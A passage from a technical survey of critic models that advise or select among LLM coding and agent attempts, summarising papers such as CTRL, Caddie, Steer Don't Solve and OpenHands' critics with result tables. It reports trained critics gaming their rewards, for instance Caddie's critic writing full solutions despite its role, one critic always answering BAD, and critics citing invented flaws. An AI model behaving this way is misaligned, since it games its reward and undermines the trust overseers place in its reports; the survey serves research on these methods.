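def count_valid(s, k):
    return at_most(s, "0", k) + at_most(s, "1", k)
```

where at_most counts the substrings with no more than k of the given character. The program counts a substring twice if it meets both conditions. For the string "01" and k = 1, it returns 6, although the string has only three substrings. The fix is to subtract the overlap.

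CTRL's critique does mention the overlap, but it also says the program fails to consider every substring, which is false because at_most counts them correctly. Its main suggestion is to replace the method with a loop that checks every substring. A program written that way gives the right answer but takes much longer on long strings, since a string of 1,000 characters has about 500,000 substrings. If it finished in time, it would pass the tests, and in training the critique would receive the full reward. A single sample can't explain the rise in timeouts, but advice like this would cause one.

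The reward depends only on the revised program, so the critic isn't penalized for a false complaint if the policy still ends up with working code. It also receives no reward for a true complaint that the policy can't act on. The critic's prompt forbids direct solutions, but the reward doesn't enforce this rule, so the critic could work out its own solution and describe it in words.

Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, measured how much of an improvement comes from the critique itself. They worked with writing tasks, not code, and had an 8-billion-parameter model revise the same texts under different conditions:

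| Feedback before the revision | Change in score |
|---|---|
| None | +0.97 |
| A generic critique | +1.01 |
| A critique of a different text | +0.55 |
| A critique from a critic rewarded for better revisions | +2.11 |
| A critique from a critic rewarded for the quality of the critique alone | +1.90 |
| A critique from a critic rewarded for both, and for being followed | +2.78 |

A second try with no feedback would have produced about a third of the best result. The reward behind that result comes from a judge that reads the original text, the critique and the revision. It rates whether the critique found a real weakness, whether the policy followed the advice and whether that aspect of the text improved. This worked better than rewarding only better revisions, so checking whether critiques are accurate seems to make them more useful too. But the judge decides which weaknesses are real, and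 it is a language model that may share the critic's mistakes.

A critic's usefulness also depends on which model receives its advice. Kim and colleagues trained critics for three policies and used each to improve the same 8-billion-parameter model. The critic trained for that model gave the largest gain, 3.6 points, while those trained for two smaller models gave 2.8 and 2.3. The same effect might explain why CTRL, which was trained to help Qwen2.5-Coder, was less consistent when advising GPT-4o. Kim and colleagues also kept retraining the critic as the policy improved, and later systems for code train the two together.

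A critic's verdict is easier to reward for truth than its explanation, because the tests give the right answer. Xi and colleagues found that paying critics only for correct revisions made them too conservative on school maths problems. The critics learned to protect right answers but not to repair wrong ones. A reward that favoured repairs made them too aggressive. (On CodeContests, where more than nine in ten first attempts are wrong, leaving everything alone would earn very little, which may be why CTRL didn't become conservative there.)

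Critique-RL therefore trains the critic to give correct verdicts first, then adds the reward for revisions. With a 3-billion-parameter model on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, the critic's verdicts were right 82.8% of the time, compared with 69.3% for CTRL's method. The less accurate critic's advice was still nearly as useful, since the policy's accuracy after revision was 46.1% with CTRL's method and 48.6% with Critique-RL.

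CTRL's verdicts improved mostly in stage one, where the hints showed whether each program was correct. On a 100-point scale that averages how well it recognises passing and failing programs, the critic scored 61.2 before training, 68.6 after stage one, and 69.1 after reinforcement learning.

A correct verdict can also rest on an invented flaw. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes this problem in a model trained to grade mathematical proofs, which could earn full reward for giving a flawed proof the right score even if the errors it cited didn't exist. The remedy was a second model that checks whether the reported errors are real and justify the score. For code, a simpler check is to run a counterexample of the kind Jin and Chen want judges to supply, though CTRL's critiques don't have to include one. In the substring example, the input "01" would have confirmed the double counting, while no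 input could have supported the claim that at_most skips substrings.

In CTRL's training loop, tests catch bad revisions, and nobody relies on the critique's explanation. But a developer who read the critique of the substring program might waste time looking for a fault in `at_most`, the only part of the program that worked.

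## Critics that advise an agent during a task

CTRL's critic comments on a finished program, which the policy can then rewrite in full. An agent fixing a bug in a large repository may take dozens of steps, each building on the files it has opened, the edits it has made and its theory of the cause. If it picks the wrong file at step 5, its later tests and edits may all concern that file. A review of the final patch could identify the mistake, but by then the agent may have used up its budget. *Learning When and How to Intervene* (2026) adds that an early mistake can stay hidden for several steps, until recovery is difficult or impossible.

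A critic that comments earlier in a task has less evidence. *Opera* (Mei, Hu et al., 2026) points out that in unfinished work it is hard to tell a mistake from a reasonable intermediate step. An agent that has read ten files without editing any may be lost, or it may be about to find the bug. So the critic has to decide whether to comment at all, as well as what to say.

### A repair that changed course at step 10

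Gandhi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Steer, Don't Solve*, describe a repair to Django, a Python web framework. The agent was trying to add a method called `__iter__` to a class called Paginator. It used sed, a command-line text editor, in roughly this way:

```sh
sed -i '/def page_range(self):/a <the new method>' paginator.py
```

The command inserts the new text after every line that matches the pattern, so running it again inserts another copy. By step 10, the agent had run it repeatedly, and the file contained several `__iter__` methods.

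At that point the critic identified two errors, repeating a step and using the wrong tool. It warned that the file was now corrupted and told the agent to look at the file, stop using sed and insert a single copy with a Python script. The agent submitted a correct patch ten steps later. Without the critic, the same agent had failed this task. With only one review, at the end of a 40-step run, the agent could have spent 30 steps working on a corrupted file.

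A bad comment at the same stage can make the agent's work worse. In another Django repair, an untrained critic told the agent at step 10 to run a test script that the agent hadn't set up. The agent stopped correcting its own work and submitted a corrupted file.

### How a small model learned to give strategic advice

Gandhi and colleagues first tried Claude Opus 4.6 as the critic. It helped a lot but was expensive, so they trained much smaller models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, to imitate it.

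The training data came from two open models' attempts at 500 software tasks. Every five steps, Opus read the run so far and wrote a critique. It checked for 12 kinds of error, such as repeating a step or misunderstanding the problem, and cited evidence for any it found. It then judged whether the agent was on track and gave one or two sentences of guidance. The prompt told Opus to intervene only on clear evidence, and not to write code or commands, or to say where in the code to look.

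The small models learned to reproduce these critiques by supervised fine-tuning. Gandhi and colleagues discarded badly formatted critiques but kept those from failed runs, so at this stage they did not check whether the advice helped. A language model then judged 132 critiques and rated 67% of Opus's guidance as both correct and specific, compared with 29% of the student's. Most of the student's other guidance was broadly right but too vague.

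The 4B critic therefore got a second round of training with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the better of two outputs more probable and the worse one less probable. The critic wrote ten critiques at each point, and Opus chose the best and the worst.

### Gains on SWE-bench Verified

During a task, the trained critic comments every 5 or 10 steps. The results below use whichever interval worked better, which slightly favours the critic. The agents' weights stay frozen, and each run is limited to 150 steps. The table shows the percentage of SWE-bench Verified's 500 issues that each agent resolved, and the percentage of runs in which it submitted a patch before the limit.

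| Agent | No critic | Untrained 4B critic | Trained 4B critic | Submitted, no critic | Submitted, trained critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 8.8 | 10.2 | 14.4 | 74.8 | 69.2 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 20.0 | 20.2 | 26.2 | 92.6 | 99.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3.0 | 6.8 | 14.8 | 58.4 | 99.6 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 21.6 | 29.8 | 35.8 | 36.0 | 79.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.4 | 16.8 | 34.8 | 95.2 | 99.2 |
| o3-mini | 19.0 | 20.4 | 28.2 | 99.4 | 100 |

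(An 8B critic with supervised fine-tuning alone did slightly better for two agents, taking GLM-4.7-Flash to 37.6% and o3-mini to 29.4%.)

Some of these gains may come from reminding the agent to submit rather than from better strategy. After step 100, the critic's prompt includes the number of steps remaining and an instruction to prioritise submission. Without a critic, GLM-4.7-Flash failed to submit anything in 64% of its runs, and even an untrained critic raised its score by 8.2 points, out of an eventual gain of 14.2. A plain reminder to submit, with no critic, would have been a useful control.

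That explanation doesn't work for GPT-OSS-120B, which nearly always submitted a patch anyway. The untrained critic made the model perform worse. The trained critic raised its score by 14.4 points, and the share of tasks in which the model edited at least one of the right files rose from 57.4% to 75.8%.

The training tasks came from the same software projects as the benchmark, though not from the same issues, so the critic may have benefited from training on those projects. On 300 issues in other programming languages, the 8B critic's advice raised the scores of two agents by 2.0 points each, or six issues, according to the paper's results table, though the introduction gives 2.6 to 3.6 points.

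Running either Qwen agent with a critic cost $0.17 to $0.27 per task in total when the critic was Opus, and $0.03 to $0.04 when it was the trained 8B model. Qwen3-Next-80B cost $0.08 per task without a critic. It cost less with the 8B critic because it finished in fewer steps, so extra computation during the task can't explain its higher score. These figures exclude the cost of training the critic.

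### Steering and solving

Qwen3-32B resolved 40.6% of issues when the prompt let its critic, Opus, suggest specific code, compared with 26.8% when Opus could give only strategic advice. But the agent often copied Opus's code. With detailed advice, more than 30% of the lines in its final patch came directly from the critic in 23 of 50 tasks. With strategic advice, that happened in one task.

Copying the critic's advice works when the critic has the right answer. But in one task from Sphinx, a documentation tool, Opus, the critic, suggested either changing existing classes or perhaps adding a new one. The agent chose the wrong option, adding a new class and writing 46 lines of code around it.

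Gandhi and colleagues argue that a small critic should stick to strategy because it can't reliably write the fix. The direct evidence is thin. An 8B critic trained on strategic critiques beat one trained on detailed critiques by 1.2 points (six issues) with one agent and 0.6 points (three issues) with the other. The critic trained on strategic critiques also didn't always keep to strategy. In a repair to SymPy, a mathematics library, it gave the agent a file name and line number.

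The agent can also ignore advice, whether good or bad. In a third Django task, the critic commented 13 times. At steps 60 and 100, it told the agent that it was stuck in a loop viewing the same code and recommended looking at the same function both times, but the agent had stopped acting on the advice.

### Caddie: rewarding advice for what happens next

In *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes*, Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues (2026) trained a critic without a teacher's critiques. Their method, Caddie, extends CTRL's outcome-based reward to advice given partway through a task:

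1. A frozen agent starts a task, and the system stops it at a random step. The state is everything the agent has seen and done so far.
2. The critic reads the state and writes 16 different critiques.
3. The system makes 16 copies of the state and adds one critique to each. The agent continues from each copy until the task ends.
4. Each critique earns a reward based on whether its continuation succeeded, and a variant of GRPO updates the critic.

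Nobody has to label individual steps as right or wrong, which is useful because a step that looks wasted may have gathered information the agent needed.

After training, the agent decides when to consult the critic, using a tool it can call up to three times. The prompt encourages it to request a critique, for example when searches stop making progress.

Polezhaev and colleagues trained 4B critics on two kinds of task. MuSiQue asks questions that require combining two to four facts, which the agent looks up either in 20 supplied passages or in Wikipedia. ALFWorld is a text simulation of household chores. These are the success rates of a 4B agent:

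| Critic | MuSiQue, supplied passages | MuSiQue, Wikipedia | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.6% | 10.4% | 23.8% |
| The same 4B model, untrained | 23.3% | 16.1% | 20.2% |
| Kimi K3, a much larger model, untrained | 29.1% | 19.2% | 30.2% |
| Caddie | 46.9% | 21.1% | 49.7% |

With the supplied passages, the critic also helped larger agents it had never trained with, raising Qwen3.8-27B from 46.6% to 55.9% and Kimi K3 from 38.6% to 51.0%. With Wikipedia, Qwen3.8-27B gained less than one point. The critics trained on MuSiQue usually helped on customer-service and web-research tasks, but one lowered Qwen3.8-27B's web-research score from 48.8% to 44.5%.

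Polezhaev and colleagues highlight that the 4B agent with Caddie beat Kimi K3, which had no critic. However, Kimi K3 also did worse than Qwen3.8-27B on this test. The test limits the agent to a short context and accepts only answers that match a reference almost word for word. Part of what the critic learned may be how to get an answer accepted in this format.

A critic trained on outcomes can also learn to solve the task for the agent. On maths problems, Caddie's critic began writing out solutions for the agent to copy after a few hundred training steps. The reward encourages this because the agent succeeds whenever it copies a correct solution. This is harder but still possible in tasks that need tools. In one customer-service task, the critic told the agent which function to call and gave it the item number.

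Polezhaev and colleagues didn't test Caddie on code. One obstacle is that each continuation needs an identical copy of the environment, which for a software task may include running processes as well as files.

### When should the critic speak?

An early comment can prevent the most wasted work, but it can also disrupt an agent that was doing fine. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (*The Intervention Paradox*, 2026) trained a small critic to predict whether an agent would fail. It rated a step from a failing run as riskier than one from a successful run about 94% of the time. When it predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action or added a warning.

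On a question-answering benchmark, these interventions cut the success rate of one agent, MiniMax-M2.1, from 64% to 38%. Nearly all the harm came from interruptions at the first two steps, when the agent was about to succeed. A single interruption could make it abandon a correct answer and start searching, which triggered more interruptions.

As with repeated revision, whether interventions help depends on how many failing runs they rescue and how many successful runs they ruin. In a pilot on ALFWorld, interventions rescued about 12% of failing runs and ruined about 56% of successful ones. At those rates, they would help only an agent that failed more than 82% of the time. The agent failed 89% of the time, and in the full test the best method raised its success rate by 2.8 percentage points.

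Better predictions would have helped only a little. Vasudev and colleagues estimate that intervening only in runs that were going to fail would have added 4 to 8 points on the question-answering benchmark. But their critic gave a generic warning or undid a step, without explaining what was wrong. Caddie's much larger gains suggest that this limit doesn't apply to a critic trained to give useful advice. Still, more detailed feedback isn't always better. When Vasudev and colleagues replaced the generic warning with an explanation written by the agent's own model, one agent did better, but MiniMax-M2.1's score fell further, from 36.7% to 24.7%.

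Small changes in timing can matter even with a trained critic. When Caddie's critic gave a single comment at step 3, the 4B agent answered 17.8% of MuSiQue questions correctly, compared with 30.9% at step 4 and 33.7% at step 5. A 30B agent did best with advice at step 4. Some of these differences have a clear explanation, such as a comment arriving just after an airline agent has committed to the wrong database entry, but Polezhaev and colleagues couldn't explain them all.

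Letting the agent decide when to request a comment avoids a fixed schedule, but agents don't always choose well. An agent that is confident in a wrong theory has little reason to ask for help. In one comparison on Wikipedia questions, Qwen3.8-27B scored 25.9% with a comment at step 4 and 19.1% when it could request one comment at any step.

In Opera, which Mei and colleagues built, the critic reviews the run every five or ten turns, and also when the agent repeats a failed command, goes six actions without a successful edit or tries to finish. The critic can stay silent, but if it proposes a comment, a separate call to the critic model checks whether the evidence supports the comment and whether the correction is necessary. *Wink* (2026) describes another system that steps in when it detects misbehaviour. *Learning When and How to Intervene* proposes checking each action before it runs, so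 that the critic can allow it, redirect the agent or pause for a human.

With GPT-5.6 Sol as the critic, Opera raised Qwen3.8-27B's score in three coding benchmarks:

| Benchmark | No critic | Opera without checks | Opera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 65.9% | 68.5% | 73.8% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, 100 tasks | 75.3% | 78.3% | 79.3% |
| DeepSWE | 32.4% | 36.9% | 41.3% |

The checks also cover decisions that a problem is fixed, so the table doesn't show the effect of filtering out bad comments on its own. Qwen3.8-27B is a much stronger coding agent than those in the Gandhi study, so critics can help capable agents too. But stronger agents in the Opera experiments also failed more tasks that they would otherwise have solved, perhaps because they acted on advice more readily.

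### Advice from people and advice from failures

Writing the advice once, before the agent starts, would take less compute. Ray and Goyal (2026) tried this in *From Agent Failures to Text Policies* with two frozen 7B models playing short text games. People wrote eight rules, one for each type of game, averaging 26 words each. In other experiments, the models wrote rules based on their own earlier attempts. All the rules stayed fixed during the test.

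| Source of the rules | Change from a fixed prompt, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| People | +5.00 | 1.88 to 9.38 |
| Step-by-step records of the agent's attempts | −1.88 | −5.62 to 1.88 |
| Different actions tried from the same point | −1.25 | −3.75 to 0.00 |
| GEPA, an automatic search for better prompts | +1.25 | −3.13 to 5.63 |

The human rules raised success from 15.6% to 20.6%, so the agents could follow good advice. The generated rules didn't reliably help. (GEPA's interval includes a gain of five points, so the experiment can't rule out that it works as well as human advice.)

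One likely reason is that the 7B models were poor at drawing general lessons. Ray and Goyal read 32 of the generated rules and judged only seven to be sound strategies that an agent could carry out. Nine were too generic, and the other 16 were wrong, malformed or tied to details of one game. A rule for finding a coin, for example, depended on an open south door and told the agent to take the coin even if none was visible. The people who wrote rules understood the games and didn't have to work from a few failures.

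The system also chose badly among its rules. It accepted a coin rule that cut successes from 5 to 1 in 20 games, and rejected an arithmetic rule that raised them from 1 to 2. Eight validation games per type were too few to tell good rules from bad ones.

Caddie's results suggest that small models can learn to give good advice if they get enough feedback on it. Before training, its 4B critic helped the agent little on MuSiQue with supplied passages and made it worse on ALFWorld. Training then compared groups of critiques from the same state over hundreds or thousands of updates. Ray and Goyal's experiment with different actions from the same point produced only 19 informative comparisons and seven valid rules, and it didn't train the model that wrote the rules.

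Caddie's critic also has an easier job in one respect, because it can see the situation it is advising on, while a rule written in advance has to specify when it applies. For example, "search again" is good advice for an agent that stops too early but bad advice for one that already has the answer. In Caddie's web-research tests, the 4B agent gained most from suggestions to search for something specific, while Qwen3.8-27B gained most from being told to answer with the evidence it had.

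### What remains when the critic is switched off

Gandhi et al. and Polezhaev et al. trained the critics but not the agents, so Qwen3-32B would go back to resolving about 9% of SWE-bench issues without a critic. Ray and Goyal's rules last longer because they stay in the prompt until someone deletes them.

Lasting improvement requires training the agent, either on critic-guided runs, as Mei and colleagues also did, or directly on the task. Polezhaev and colleagues trained their 4B agent directly. Without a critic, it scored 49.7% on MuSiQue with supplied passages, slightly above the original agent's 46.9% with a critic. Adding the original critic raised the trained agent's score by only 2.0 points, but a new critic trained with that agent raised it to 63.6%.

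A separate critic is easier to reuse across agents. Gandhi and colleagues' 4B-parameter critic improved six agents without changing their weights. One of them was o3-mini, whose weights OpenAI hasn't released.

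## OpenHands: using a critic to choose among several attempts

A critic can also improve an agent's results by picking the best of several attempts at the same task (best-of-n selection), without giving the agent any advice. OpenHands has trained two critics to do this, one in 2025 and one in 2026.

### What five attempts can gain

If an agent solves a task 30% of the time and its attempts are independent, the chance that five attempts include a correct one is

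1 − 0.7^5 = 83%

Choosing one of the five at random still succeeds only 30% of the time. How much of the gap the system recovers depends on the critic. Suppose that the critic simply accepts or rejects each attempt, and that the system submits a random one of those it accepts (or a random one of all five if it accepts none). With invented critics, the results are:

| Critic | Correct attempts accepted | Wrong attempts accepted | Success with 5 attempts | Success with very many |
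|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 30% | 30% |
| Basic | 80% | 20% | 58% | 63% |
| Misses half as many correct attempts | 90% | 20% | 62% | 66% |
| Makes half as many false acceptances | 80% | 10% | 67% | 77% |
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 83% | 100% |

Halving the critic's false acceptances helps more than halving its false rejections, because the system needs only one correct attempt but can submit any wrong one the critic accepts. As the number of attempts grows, the success rate levels off at the critic's precision, the share of accepted attempts that are correct.

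Real attempts aren't independent in this way, because some tasks are harder than others. An agent might solve half its tasks 60% of the time and never solve the other half. It would also average 30%, but five attempts would include a correct one for only 49% of its tasks.

### Choosing the next step instead of the finished attempt

Best-of-n selection uses the critic only after every attempt is complete, while guided search uses it earlier, to decide which unfinished attempt to continue. *Leveraging training and search for better software engineering agents* (2024), from the cloud-computing company Nebius, describes a simple version. At each step, the agent proposes four possible actions, the critic scores them, and the agent carries out only the best one.

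This raised the share of issues that Nebius' agent resolved by about half. Guided search can find a solution that the agent would rarely have reached alone, but a critic that misjudges an early step can rule out the only approach that would have worked. More thorough methods keep several unfinished attempts open and return to them later, which requires copying or restoring the whole environment. The Caddie critic would face the same obstacle in software tasks.

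Nebius also used its critic to choose among finished attempts, and found that adding attempts sometimes lowered the success rate. The critic gave high scores to some unusual but wrong attempts, and one of these was more likely to appear as the agent made more attempts. The problem went away when guided search produced the attempts. Guided search and critic selection together, with ten attempts, solved 48% of a 50-issue sample and 40.6% of the whole SWE-bench Verified benchmark.

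### OpenHands' first critic

*SOTA on SWE-Bench Verified with Inference-Time Scaling and Critic Model* (Wang, April 2025) reported that OpenHands' agent resolved 60.6% of the benchmark's 500 issues with one attempt and 66.4% with five, a difference of 29 issues.

The agent ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and made the attempts. According to OpenHands, the system first discarded patches that failed either regression tests, which check that existing features still work, or tests that reproduced the reported bug. The critic then scored only the remaining attempts, so some of the 5.8-point gain may be due to the tests.

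The critic was a version of Qwen2.5-Coder with 32 billion parameters that read an attempt and returned a number, with no written comments. Its training data came from attempts that had passed or failed a task's tests. A successful attempt earned 1 for its last action, and each earlier action earned 0.99 times the value of the next:

r_t = 0.99 × r_(t+1)

The first action in a successful 50-action attempt has a target of 0.61, while every action in a failed attempt has a target of zero. So the critic learned which actions tend to precede success, but a wasted search in a successful attempt got nearly as much credit as the edit that fixed the bug.

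The score put OpenHands at the top of the leaderboard at the time. By February 2026 the best reported result was 80.9%.

### Learning from 24 behaviours and a few outcomes

OpenHands built its second critic from records of people working with its agent. In *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) divided about 38,000 conversations into 151,837 segments. Each segment begins with a user's request and ends when the agent declares it has finished.

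Most segments have no clear outcome. The team could tell for only 6% of segments whether a pull request containing the agent's work was merged. For 4%, it could also measure code survival, the share of the lines written in that segment that remained in the final merged change.

To learn from the other segments, Wang and colleagues defined 24 features that a reader can find in the conversation itself. Thirteen describe problems with the agent's behaviour, such as skipping tests, repeating a failed action or adding features nobody requested. Nine describe the user's reply, including corrections, frustration and requests to undo the work. The last two describe infrastructure failures. OpenAI's o3 labelled every segment without information on whether the code had survived or been merged.

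Wang and colleagues then trained a 4-billion-parameter model to predict all the features and, where it was known, the outcome. The critic can therefore learn even from segments with no known outcome, for example to recognise when an agent ignored an error message. It takes about one second per segment, compared with 17 seconds for o3.

The critic's feedback is limited to these features, so it can estimate how likely it is that the agent tested too little, but it can't identify which test was missing. Selection depends only on the critic's predicted chance of success.

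### Best of eight, on 148 tasks

To test the critic, the team ran the agent eight times on each SWE-bench Verified issue, four times with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and four with Claude Opus 4.5. The team evaluated selection on the 148 issues where some runs passed and others failed, since the choice makes no difference on the rest.

| How the system chose one of eight runs | Issues resolved, of the 148 |
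|---|---|
| At random | 57.9% |
| Critic trained on benchmark runs only | 45.6% |
| Critic trained on code survival, without the 24 features | 63.6% |
| Critic trained on code survival and the 24 features | 73.8% |

A gain of 15.9 points on 148 issues amounts to about 4.7 points on all 500. An appendix table that appears to cover the full benchmark shows nearly the same gain, from 73.2% to 77.8%. A perfect selector would score 100% on the 148 issues, so the critic closed a bit more than a third of the gap between the baseline and perfect selection.

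Even this gain may come partly from the critic telling the two Claude models apart. When the critic chose among four runs by the same model, it beat random choice by only 3.9 points for Sonnet and 2.6 for Opus. Another critic, trained to predict the exact share of surviving lines, was slightly better than random within each model's runs. But when it chose from all eight runs, it scored 45.6%, the same as the benchmark-trained critic and 12 points below random.

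One explanation is that both critics nearly always chose runs by the weaker model. If so, that model succeeded in about 46% of its runs on these issues and the other in about 70%, because the two rates must average 57.9%. Always choosing a run by the stronger model would then score about 70% without a critic. I infer this from the published averages. Wang and colleagues compare their critic with random choice, but not with this rule.

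The features seem to make the critic less dependent on patterns specific to one model. Without them, the critic trained on code survival gained 7.0 points on Sonnet's runs but lost 8.1 points on Opus's.

### Stopping at the first good attempt

Making eight attempts and discarding seven takes a lot of compute. With early stopping, the agent makes one attempt at a time, and the system accepts the first one that scores above a threshold of 0.5. Using the same threshold for every task requires scores to mean roughly the same thing across tasks, whereas best-of-eight selection only requires them to rank the attempts at one task correctly.

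OpenHands' *Learning to Verify AI-Generated Code* (2026) reports that early stopping beat random choice by 17.7 points. Early stopping used an average of 1.35 attempts, 83% fewer than eight, though choosing randomly would need only one.

The 17.7-point gain is hard to interpret because the benchmark-trained critic, which chose worse than chance among eight runs, also produced a gain of 12.9 points in this test. A critic that ranks attempts this badly shouldn't help much as a filter, so some of the gain may come from how the team calculated it. The small number of attempts is easier to believe than the size of the gain.

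### Why benchmark training failed on real outcomes

Critics trained only on benchmark runs did no better than guessing on real sessions. Wang and colleagues measured this with AUC, the chance that a critic scores a random success above a random failure, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. The AUC was 0.48 for predicting merges and 0.45 for predicting code survival.

The table compares success rates, in percentage points, when o3 detected a behaviour and when it did not. SWE-Gym is a set of training tasks similar to SWE-bench.

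| Behaviour | SWE-bench | SWE-Gym | Real sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete implementation | −21 | −21 | +1 |
| Too little testing | −21 | −14 | −1 |
| Repeating a failed action | −20 | −19 | +6 |
| Misunderstanding the goal | −25 | −16 | −5 |
| User asks to remove or undo work | – | – | −13 |

On a benchmark, an agent that leaves the work unfinished fails the tests, and the task ends. A real user can ask for the missing part in the next message, and every line the agent wrote in the first segment may survive. A critic that has learned to penalise unfinished work will then predict failure for a segment that counts as a success. A request to undo the work, the strongest warning sign in the table, can't occur on a benchmark because no user replies.

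Developers also judge patches by standards that tests don't measure. In METR's study, maintainers often rejected patches for poor code quality even when the patches had passed the tests.

But different standards can't be the whole explanation, since the benchmark-trained critic also chose badly on SWE-bench itself. It learned from only 4,238 runs, while the others learned from about 150,000 segments. An experiment with equal amounts of data would show how much the type of data matters.

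### Surviving code or merged pull requests?

With the 24 features included, the critic trained on code survival reached an AUC of 0.69 on real sessions, while the one trained on merges reached 0.58. Wang and colleagues conclude that code survival is the better training signal, even though they had fewer examples of it.

Code survival assigns credit more precisely than merging does. Suppose an agent writes a login page in one segment and a broken search function in the next, and the developer rewrites the search function before merging the pull request. Both segments count as successes if the label is the merge, but only the login page segment does if the label is survival. A merge also depends on who reviews the change. When METR showed maintainers human-written patches that their projects had already merged, the maintainers accepted only 68% of them.

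The two AUC figures come from different tests, however, because each critic predicted a different outcome. Without the 24 features, the AUCs are almost equal, at 0.65 for survival and 0.64 for merges. On SWE-bench, where both critics took the same test, the survival critic chose better among eight runs, scoring 63.6% to 57.1% without the features and 73.8% to 72.1% with them. The difference with the features is only two or three issues.

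Wang and colleagues also credit survival with capturing partial success, but their best critic didn't use that information. It counted a segment as successful only if every line survived, so the example in which 30 of 40 lines survived was a failure. The critic trained on the exact fraction had an AUC of just 0.51. Survival's advantage therefore probably comes from linking the outcome to the right segment.

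### Nebius: reasoning before the verdict

Nebius' first critic scored an attempt in a single pass. Nebius' *Reasoning critics enable better parallel search for software engineering agents* describes critics the company tried in 2025 that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict of GOOD or BAD. Jin and Chen's prompts put the verdict first.

A binary verdict can't rank ten attempts, so Nebius ran the critic ten times on each attempt and used the share of GOOD verdicts as the score. Selection kept improving as the number of runs per attempt rose to about 20.

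Nebius started with a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek. With prompting alone, the model accepted too many failed attempts, despite instructions to reject anything doubtful. Nebius then trained it with reinforcement learning, using a method close to GRPO. In the first trial, it learned to answer BAD every time, which received a decent reward because most attempts in the data were failures. Nebius fixed this by balancing the data.

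Nebius compared three reward schemes. The last column, derived from the other four, gives the lowest confidence at which accepting an attempt earns more reward on average than rejecting it.

| Scheme | Accept correct | Reject wrong | Accept wrong | Reject correct | Confidence needed to accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Stricter | 0.8 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 | 65% |
| Strictest | 0.5 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 80% |

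Each critic chose among ten attempts at each of 50 issues. One of the stricter critics chose best, and the balanced one did worst of the reasoning critics. The critic that was only prompted, which had high recall and low precision, chose about as well as a strict critic with low recall and high precision. The prompted critic sometimes found a correct attempt when the strict one had given every attempt zero, but the strict one more often avoided wrong attempts that looked convincing.

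Both also beat the single-pass critic when there were many attempts to rank, although the single-pass critic was at least as good at classifying individual attempts. The sample was so small that each issue counted for two percentage points. On attempts by unfamiliar agents, the stricter reasoning critics again did better than the single-pass critic, though only slightly when the agent was strong. The prompted critic did no better than chance on the stronger agent's attempts.

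The written reasoning shows how a critic can reject a patch that passes. In one issue, Sphinx documented every function in a module even though its list of public names, `__all__`, was empty. The agent's patch, which passed the tests, returned no functions in that case. One critic wrote that the logs didn't clearly show that the fix had worked, but accepted the agent's claim and answered GOOD. A stricter critic objected that the patch also affected classes, which might have an `__all__` attribute too, and answered BAD.

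The strict critic's design objection was reasonable, and a maintainer might have raised it too. But the critic, which had no way to open the file, also wrote out parts of Sphinx from memory, and its version of one method doesn't match the real code.

Missing information caused the confident false acceptances that Nebius examined by hand. In a Django task, the agent changed a function's arguments and tested the change successfully, but never found a second function in another file that needed the same change. That file didn't appear in the attempt, so a critic couldn't have found the mistake by reasoning about the attempt alone.

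### Agentic Rubrics: a checklist written from the repository

Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, address this gap by having an agent explore the repository before anyone judges a patch. The agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5, writes a checklist of about 20 requirements, each with a weight from 1 to 3. GPT-5 then marks each requirement as met or not met by a patch, without running any code:

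score = total weight of the requirements met / total weight of all requirements

For the /safedir function, an invented checklist might look like this:

| Requirement | Weight | Uses startswith() | Uses commonpath | Resolves links, then uses commonpath |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compares directories, not characters | 3 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Resolves symbolic links first | 3 | No | No | Yes |
| Raises PermissionError for outside paths | 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
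| Leaves unrelated code alone | 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Score | | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1.00 |

Raghavendra and colleagues had two open models produce 16 patches for each issue in SWE-bench Verified, and compared ways of choosing one:

| How the system chose | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 22.6% | 39.6% |
| The patch most similar to the others | 33.2% | 47.6% |
| Tests written by Claude | 33.6% | 49.0% |
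| Similarity to a patch written by Claude | 35.0% | 49.6% |
| GPT-5's direct judgement of each patch | 37.1% | 50.2% |
| Checklist | 40.6% | 54.2% |
| Perfect choice | 51.4% | 65.6% |

The checklist closed more than half of the gap between random and perfect choice for both models. Writing the checklist and grading 16 times cost about $0.29 per issue, compared with $0.52 for writing tests. Grading doesn't require an especially strong model, since GPT-5-mini's result was only 1.6 points lower. Writing the checklist does require one, since the result for Qwen3-Coder's patches fell from 54% to between 43% and 45% when open models wrote the checklists.

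When Claude wrote the checklist from the issue description alone, the scores dropped by 4.0 and 1.4 points, to 36.6% and 52.8%. For Qwen3-32B, the score was then about the same as when GPT-5 judged each patch directly. So splitting the judgement into written requirements helped in one of the two cases, and looking at the repository helped in both.

A checklist written with knowledge of the repository can be too specific. If it requires an edit to a particular class in a particular file, a correct fix elsewhere would fail that requirement. Even the human-written fixes averaged only 0.82 on Claude's checklists, and they lost points most often on where to make the edit.

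In *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents*, Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues (2026) told the checklist writer to include only requirements that any correct solution could meet. They scored 7,291 patches from 15 systems. On average, a patch that passed the tests outranked a failing patch for the same task about 83% of the time. Among passing patches, those that resembled the human fix still scored higher.

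### What the written reasons add

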